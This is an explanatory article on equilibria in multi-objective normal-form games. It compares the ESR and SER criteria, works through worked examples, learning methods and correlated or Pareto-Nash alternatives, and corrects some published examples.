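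Replacing the sudden drop in utility with a steep slope gives the game an equilibrium. Suppose the courier loses 10 units of utility for each unit by which average safety falls below 0. The utility is now continuous, and there is an equilibrium in which the courier takes the shortcut half the time and the thief waits there 55% of the time. Average safety is then −0.05, slightly below the target. A designer whose threshold is absolute can't accept that shortfall and has to check whether the particular game has an equilibrium.

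### Two players who prefer extremes

Quasiconcave utilities guarantee an equilibrium, but the 2022 paper shows that a game can have no equilibrium even if every player's utility is strictly convex. Strict convexity means that a mixture of two different vectors is always worth less than the corresponding average of their utilities. In the paper's example, both players have the utility p₁² + p₂².

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
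|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | Row: (2, 0), Column: (1, 0) | Row: (1, 0), Column: (0, 2) |
| **Row plays B** | Row: (0, 1), Column: (2, 0) | Row: (0, 2), Column: (0, 1) |

The row player gets 4 when the actions match and 1 when they differ, while the column player gets 1 when they match and 4 when they differ. This is matching pennies, so there is no pure equilibrium. Under ESR, both players can toss fair coins and get 2.5 each.

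Under SER, neither player will mix actions. If the column player mixes evenly, the row player's expected vector is (1.5, 0) from A and (0, 1.5) from B, each worth 2.25. An even mixture of the two gives (0.75, 0.75), which is worth only 1.125. A always rewards the row player in the first objective and B in the second, so the vectors are never equal and mixing them is always worse than playing the better one. The same holds for the column player. Any equilibrium would therefore have to be pure, but the game has no pure equilibrium.

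Both players in this game always prefer more of each objective, so perverse preferences don't explain why it has no Nash equilibrium. Lin and colleagues also adapt an example from Röpke's work in which the utilities are continuous and rise strictly with every objective. Because Nash equilibria can be missing, they argue for the Pareto-Nash equilibrium, which always exists in the multi-step games they study.

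There is still no general test for recognising a game without an equilibrium. *A Study of Nash Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2023) leaves broader guarantees and criteria for identifying such games to future work. A game that fails the conditions of the 2022 theorem may still have an equilibrium, because those conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

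### Different equilibria under the two criteria

Even when equilibria exist under both criteria, solving the trade-off game may not help a player who uses SER. The 2022 paper demonstrates this with a game in which both players receive the same vector and have the same utility,

u(p₁, p₂) = 0.1 × p₁ + max(0, p₁) × max(0, p₂).

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
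| **Player 1: B** | (0, 1) | (−10, 0) |

In the trade-off game, each player gets a utility of 0.1 from (A, A), 0 from (A, B) or (B, A), and −1 from (B, B). Action A is better whatever the other player does, so (A, A) is the only ESR equilibrium.

Under SER, (A, A) is not an equilibrium. If one player always plays A, the other can play A with probability q and get the expected vector (q, 1 − q), which is worth

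0.1q + q(1 − q) = 1.1q − q².

This is highest at q = 11/20, where it equals 0.3025. Always playing A gives only 0.1.

The first player must also have no reason to stop always playing A. That player now gets 0.3025 too, and any use of B risks the −10 in the bottom corner. Playing B one time in ten would reduce the first player's utility to about 0.025. So there is an equilibrium in which one player always plays A and the other mixes A and B with probabilities 11/20 and 9/20, and a second with the roles swapped. There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which both play A about 90% of the time and get about 0.20 each.

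The two criteria therefore have no equilibrium in common here. The game meets the conditions of the 2022 theorem, since the utility is continuous, and quasiconcave for every payoff vector the players can produce. The theorem guarantees that an SER equilibrium exists, but not that the trade-off game will reveal it. A designer who relied on the trade-off game would recommend (A, A), and either player could then triple their utility by ignoring the advice.

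### Checking mixed deviations as well as pure ones

In an ordinary game, a designer can check a proposed equilibrium by trying each player's other actions one at a time. If no single action improves the player's payoff, no mixture of actions will either, because a mixture's payoff is an average of the payoffs of the actions in it. This check also works under ESR, but it can fail under SER because a mixture may be better than every action in it.

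This is easy to miss, as the third game in the 2020 preprint by Rădulescu and colleagues shows. The players again share each payoff vector and have the same utilities as in the (Im)balancing Act.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| **Player 1: M** | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
| **Player 1: R** | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

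The preprint and the journal version both list (L, L), (M, M) and (R, R) as pure equilibria under SER. All three are equilibria under ESR, and in each of them neither player can gain by switching to another single action. But two of them are not equilibria under SER, because player 2 can gain by switching to a mixed strategy.

When player 1 plays L, player 2 gets 4 × 1 = 4 from L and 2 from M or R. Playing L with probability 5/6 and M with probability 1/6 instead gives an expected vector of (3.5, 7/6), which is worth about 4.08. When player 1 plays R, player 2 gets 3 from R and 2 from L or M, but playing R with probability 3/4 and M with probability 1/4 gives (1.25, 2.5), which is worth 3.125.

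Only (M, M) remains, and it is an equilibrium. When player 1 plays M, player 2 gets (3, 2) from M, which is at least as good on both objectives as the payoff from any other action, so no mixture can improve on it. When player 2 plays M, player 1 gets a utility of 13 from M and 5 from either alternative. Mixing can't help player 1 because, with a convex utility, a mixture is never worth more than the best action in it.

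The gains from deviating are small, about 2% at (L, L) and 4% at (R, R), so both cells are close to equilibria, but an agent that optimises over mixed strategies would still leave either one. The mistake doesn't affect the proof that SER equilibria may not exist, which relies on the (Im)balancing Act.

For the product utility, a quick test finds such deviations without searching through all the mixtures. Near a vector (p₁, p₂) with positive entries, a small gain in the first objective raises utility by about p₂ per unit, and a small gain in the second raises it by about p₁ per unit. At (4, 1), the weights are 1 and 4. With these weights, L scores 1 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 8, while M's vector (1, 2) scores 1 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. M scores higher, so mixing in a little of it raises player 2's utility, even though switching to M entirely would halve it. At (R, R), the weights are 3 and 1, and M scores 7 while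 R scores 6. At (M, M), the weights are 2 and 3, and M scores 12, compared with 9 for L and 8 for R. If no action scores higher than the current one, no mixture improves on it, because the product is quasiconcave for positive payoffs.

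## Finding an equilibrium, and what to use when there is none

The easiest equilibria to find are pure ones, in which nobody randomises. Each player then receives the same payoff vector every time, so the outcome has the same utility under ESR and SER. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* uses this to prove that every pure equilibrium under SER is also an equilibrium under ESR. If a player can't improve their SER by switching to any other strategy, they can't improve it by switching to a single action, and single actions are the only deviations that need checking under ESR.

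The reverse can fail because a mixed strategy may be better under SER than every action in it. But it holds if every player's utility is quasiconvex, meaning that a mixture of two payoff vectors is never better than the better of the two:

u(λv + (1 − λ)w) ≤ max{u(v), u(w)} for all λ between 0 and 1.

A player with such a utility never needs to mix actions, because some single action is always at least as good as any mixture. The two criteria then have the same pure equilibria, even if the utilities are discontinuous.

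This leads to a simple algorithm, which builds the trade-off game and then keeps the cells in which no player gains by switching to another action. With two players and three actions each, there are nine cells and four switches to check in each. Extra objectives add work only to the first step, because each cell of the trade-off game has one number per player, however long the payoff vectors were.

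The algorithm also covers blended settings, where players use different criteria, and the designer doesn't need to know which players use which. This is because, under either criterion, a pure outcome is worth the same to a player and, with quasiconvex utilities, only deviations to single actions matter.

If some utilities are not quasiconvex, the algorithm can list cells that are not equilibria. In the gym game, it lists both cells in which the resident runs, although the athlete would switch from either one to a mixed strategy. But it still lists every pure equilibrium, so the designer can treat the listed cells as candidates and check mixed deviations for the SER players whose utilities are not quasiconvex.

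An empty list doesn't rule out a mixed equilibrium, as matching pennies shows. The method also requires each cell to contain a fixed payoff vector. Suppose one action yields (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability and another always yields (1.5, 0.5). For the commuter who prefers extremes, with utility p₁² + p₂², the first action gives a utility of 4 under ESR but 2 under SER, while the second gives 2.5 under both. The first action is therefore better under ESR and the second under SER, even though the utility is convex.

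The utilities that make equilibria easy to find mostly don't guarantee that one exists. Continuous quasiconcave utilities guarantee an equilibrium, but it may be mixed. Quasiconvex utilities, which suit people who like extremes, make pure equilibria easy to list, but there may be none. Linear utilities are both quasiconcave and quasiconvex, so they guarantee an equilibrium and make any pure ones easy to list.

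### Learning by repeated play

Agents can also look for an equilibrium by playing and adjusting. Rădulescu and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a simple form of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action yields. Here the estimate for action a is a vector, Q(a). After each play, the agent moves it 5% of the way towards the payoff vector p that it has just received:

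Q(a) ← Q(a) + 0.05 × (p − Q(a)).

The agent then works out which mixture of actions has the highest SER and plays it, except when it explores at random, which it does less often over time. The researchers ran each game 100 times, for 10,000 plays each time.

In the (Im)balancing Act, which has no equilibrium under SER, the agents never settled. They mostly cycled among (R, L), (L, R) and (M, M), all of which give a payoff of (2, 2).

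In the third game from the previous section, about 95% of late play fell on (L, L), (M, M) and (R, R), the three outcomes that the researchers list as pure equilibria. Under SER, only (M, M) is one. At (L, L) and (R, R), player 2 gains by switching to a mixed strategy, which forms an equilibrium with player 1 still playing L or R. Most plays in these mixed equilibria also land on (L, L) or (R, R), so a count of outcomes can't show whether the agents had settled on pure strategies or on the mixtures.

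#### Fictitious play

In 2023, Röpke and colleagues adapted fictitious play, an older method in which each player counts the opponent's past actions, treats the frequencies as a mixed strategy and chooses a best response to it. In an ordinary game, the player finds a best response by picking the action with the highest expected payoff. Under SER, the best response may be a mixed strategy, so the player has to search all mixed strategies.

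That search can miss the best response if it only looks for small improvements. In the (Im)balancing Act, with L, M and R numbered 0, 1 and 2, suppose player 2's average action is 1.2 and player 1 starts from an average of 0.5. Player 1's utility rises in small steps towards 0, where it reaches 9.28, but jumping to 2 would give 10.88. A best response must be the best strategy overall, so the general method needs a global optimiser. In this game player 1's utility is convex, so trying each single action would also work.

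Röpke and colleagues tested the method on games with infinitely many actions, which they first converted into multi-objective games. In one, the first player chooses a number x and the second a number y, both between −1 and 1. The first receives 2xy² − x² − y and the second receives the negative of that. The only equilibrium is at about x = 0.397 and y = 0.630, and the players came close to it after about 100 rounds. Fictitious play doesn't always converge, though, and this version can find only ordinary mixed equilibria, so it can't help when a game has none.

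#### Modelling and informing the other player

The agents in the 2020 experiments treated each other as part of the environment. In *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020) instead gave agents a model of their opponent. Some agents estimated the opponent's current strategy from its recent actions. Others also predicted the opponent's next change of strategy. They had to base this prediction on past changes because the agents did not know each other's utility functions.

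In games with equilibria, if one agent used modelling, play was more likely to reach the equilibrium that agent preferred. If both used it, they could reach better equilibria, and reach them more often.

The results for games without equilibria are harder to interpret. In an earlier summary, Rădulescu reported that modelling only the opponent's current strategy was neutral at best in these games. In the longer paper, agents who also anticipated each other's learning could settle on strategies described as approximate equilibria. That description is generous. In the (Im)balancing Act without the middle action, agents who knew each other's utilities learned to play both actions about equally often, which gives an average payoff of (2, 2). Their behaviour may have become steadier, but player 1 could still raise its utility from 8 to 10 by always playing L.

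Players could also tell each other what they intend or prefer. Röpke, Roijers and Nowé (2021) tested four ways of doing this in *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*. The methods were inspired by Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. In some cases the agents learned cyclic policies, which repeat a sequence of strategies instead of settling on one. A cycle can be useful under SER, as it was for the commuter who alternated journeys, but it is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. When agents could choose whether to communicate, they learned to communicate in both cooperative and self-interested settings.

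### Coordinating through signals

When a game has no Nash equilibrium, an outside device might help the players coordinate. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, the device draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and gives each player only their own recommended action. No player gains by choosing a different action if the others follow their recommendations.

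In Chicken, for example, the device could tell both drivers to swerve half the time, and otherwise tell one of them, chosen at random, to drive on and the other to swerve. If a driver is told to swerve, the other will also swerve with probability 2/3, so swerving and driving on both have an expected payoff of 4⅔. A driver told to drive on gets 7 and would get 6 by swerving. Each driver averages 5¼, compared with 4⅔ in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

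Under ESR, correlated equilibria always exist, because the trade-off game is an ordinary game. For SER, Rădulescu and colleagues distinguish two arrangements. The device may send one lasting signal, like an electricity price that holds for an hour while households decide every ten minutes whether to run an appliance. Players then score the expected payoff vector separately for each signal they might receive. Or the device may send a new signal before each play, and players then score their average payoff over all the signals.

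When the players get a fresh signal each time they play, the (Im)balancing Act has no correlated equilibrium, for the same reason it has no Nash equilibrium. Player 2 can ignore the signals to restore balance, and player 1 can ignore them to upset it.

#### A lasting signal in the (Im)balancing Act

For a lasting signal, Rădulescu and colleagues propose a device that always recommends M to player 2, and recommends L to player 1 with probability 0.75 and R with probability 0.25. Player 1 gets 10 from obeying and can't do better. Player 2 expects (2.5, 1.5) from M, which is worth 3.75. Switching to R is also worth 3.75 and switching to L is worth 1.75, so no single action is an improvement.

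However, their definition tests only single actions. If player 2 plays M and R each half the time, the expected payoff becomes (2, 2), which is worth 4, so the proposed signal is not an equilibrium if player 2 can mix actions.

Making L and R equally likely fixes the problem. Player 2 then expects (2, 2) from M, and no strategy is worth more than 4. Player 1 still gets 10 from following the recommendation. So correlated equilibria can exist where Nash equilibria do not, as the theorem states, but the published example doesn't prove this when mixed deviations are allowed.

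The experiments did not reveal the problem. The agents had to obey the 0.75/0.25 signal for the first 500 plays and could then choose freely. Player 2 eventually returned to playing M every time. It may have known too little about R to see the benefit of mixing, since the exploration schedule implies only about 33 random trials of R in the remaining 9,500 plays.

Without the middle action, the game has no lasting-signal equilibrium if players can deviate by mixing actions. If the device recommends L to player 2, player 2 will obey only if player 1 is certain to play R, because otherwise mixing in some R improves the balance. Similarly, player 2 will play R only if player 1 is certain to play L. So the device can recommend only (R, L) and (L, R). But when it recommends R to player 1, player 1 knows that player 2 will play L, and switches to L to get (4, 0). Rădulescu and colleagues left open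 whether lasting-signal equilibria always exist. This game shows that they do not always exist when players can mix and the device recommends only single actions.

The values given for the lasting 0.5/0.5 signal, 10 for player 1 and 4 for player 2, also can't occur together. The 4 comes from an average payoff of (2, 2), but if the signal lasts, player 1 plays the same action throughout. The payoff is then (3, 1) every time or (1, 3) every time, and either is worth 3 to player 2. If player 1's signal changes between plays, player 2 does get 4, but player 1's average is also (2, 2), which is worth 8 to player 1 instead of 10.

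#### Where fresh signals help

Giving a new signal before each play works well in the third game. Suppose the device recommends (L, L) or (M, M) with equal probability. The average payoff is (3.5, 1.5), worth 14.5 to player 1 and 5.25 to player 2, and neither can gain by disobeying, even with a mixed strategy. In the experiments, the agents averaged utilities of 14.99 and 5 per play with this signal, compared with 13.98 and 4.38 without it. Part of the benefit comes from avoiding (R, R), which is worse for both players than either recommended outcome.

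### Drawing a strategy once

Players can also use hierarchical strategies, which need no outside device. Each player draws a mixed strategy once and keeps to it. Röpke and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in these strategies always exists when the utilities are continuous.

In the (Im)balancing Act, player 1 tosses one coin to decide between always playing L and always playing R, and player 2 always plays M. The payoff is then always (3, 1) or always (1, 3), so player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 3. If player 2 chose an average action of y instead, its utility would be 4 − (2 − y)² after one result of the coin toss and 4 − y² after the other. The average of these is

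3 − (y − 1)²,

which is highest at y = 1, so M is a best response. Player 1 has no reason to change either, because L and R are both worth 10 and any mixture is worth less.

The players behave as they would under the 0.5/0.5 lasting signal, but here player 2's utility is correctly 3. Hierarchical strategies also work without the middle action. Player 2 then mixes L and R evenly at every play, which again gives an average action of 1.

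These equilibria are stable only if players can't react to what they see. After a few plays, player 2 could tell which way the coin had landed and switch to the action that balances the payoffs. Röpke and colleagues therefore suggest hierarchical strategies for players who must commit in advance, such as bidders who give an automated auctioneer one mixed strategy for a whole series of auctions.

The guarantee doesn't cover utilities with sudden jumps, though an equilibrium may still exist. In the courier game from the previous section, if the courier and the thief each toss a coin at the start and keep to one road, neither gains by changing strategy. But there is a one-in-four chance that both choose the shortcut, which breaks the courier's safety rule for the whole run. The courier's expected utility is 0, no more than from always taking the main road, so a courier with an absolute safety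 rule would have little reason to use this equilibrium.

### Settling for Pareto-Nash equilibrium

A designer who doesn't know the utility functions can look for a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, in which no player alone can improve one objective without worsening another. Lin and colleagues prove that every finite multi-step game has one. They give each player any set of positive weights on the objectives and take a Nash equilibrium of the resulting single-objective game. No player alone can raise their weighted sum at that equilibrium, so none can improve one objective without worsening another. They also extend Shapley's converse to these games, so trying every set of positive weights finds every Pareto-Nash equilibrium.

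How much the Pareto-Nash concept narrows the choice depends on the game. In the third game, only (L, L), (M, M) and (R, R) of the nine cells are Pareto-Nash equilibria. In the (Im)balancing Act, the two payoffs always add up to 4, so improving one objective always worsens the other. Every joint strategy, pure or mixed, is therefore a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. A Pareto-Nash equilibrium always exists, but in this game the concept doesn't help the designer choose, and players who know their own utilities would still want to deviate.

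A Pareto-Nash equilibrium can also be inefficient, because it rules out only improvements that one player can make alone, and players who changed strategies together might improve every objective. Mannion and Rădulescu (2023), in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, found that a game's Nash equilibria can all be inefficient in this way. They studied the following game under SER, with both players receiving the same vector.

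| | Column: L | Column: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: L** | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| **Row: R** | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

Each player had a Cobb-Douglas utility, p₁ʷ × p₂¹⁻ʷ, where w is the weight on the first objective. Mannion and Rădulescu tried weights and strategies in steps of 0.01. For some pairs of weights, they found Nash equilibria but none that were Pareto optimal, because some other joint strategy dominated each one. They left a mathematical proof for later work because a grid search like this can miss equilibria.

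In one case simple enough to prove by hand, w is 1 for the row player, who then cares only about the first objective, and 0.42 for the column player. The column player's best response always plays L with some positive probability, whatever the row player does. The row player therefore always plays L, since this raises the first payoff whenever the column player plays L. The column player's best response is then to play L with probability 0.55. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and its average payoff is (2.1, 1.45). If the row player instead played L with probability 0.8 and the column player with probability 0.62, the average payoff would be about (2.12, 1.46), which is slightly better on both objectives.

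Mannion and Rădulescu conclude that designers shouldn't rely on Pareto optimality alone, because there may be no stable outcome among the Pareto optimal strategies. That is right if the players will act independently, but in this example they could do much better with a shared signal. If a device recommends (L, L) with probability 0.6 and (R, R) with probability 0.4 before each play, the average payoff rises to (2.2, 1.8), and neither player gains by ignoring the recommendation.
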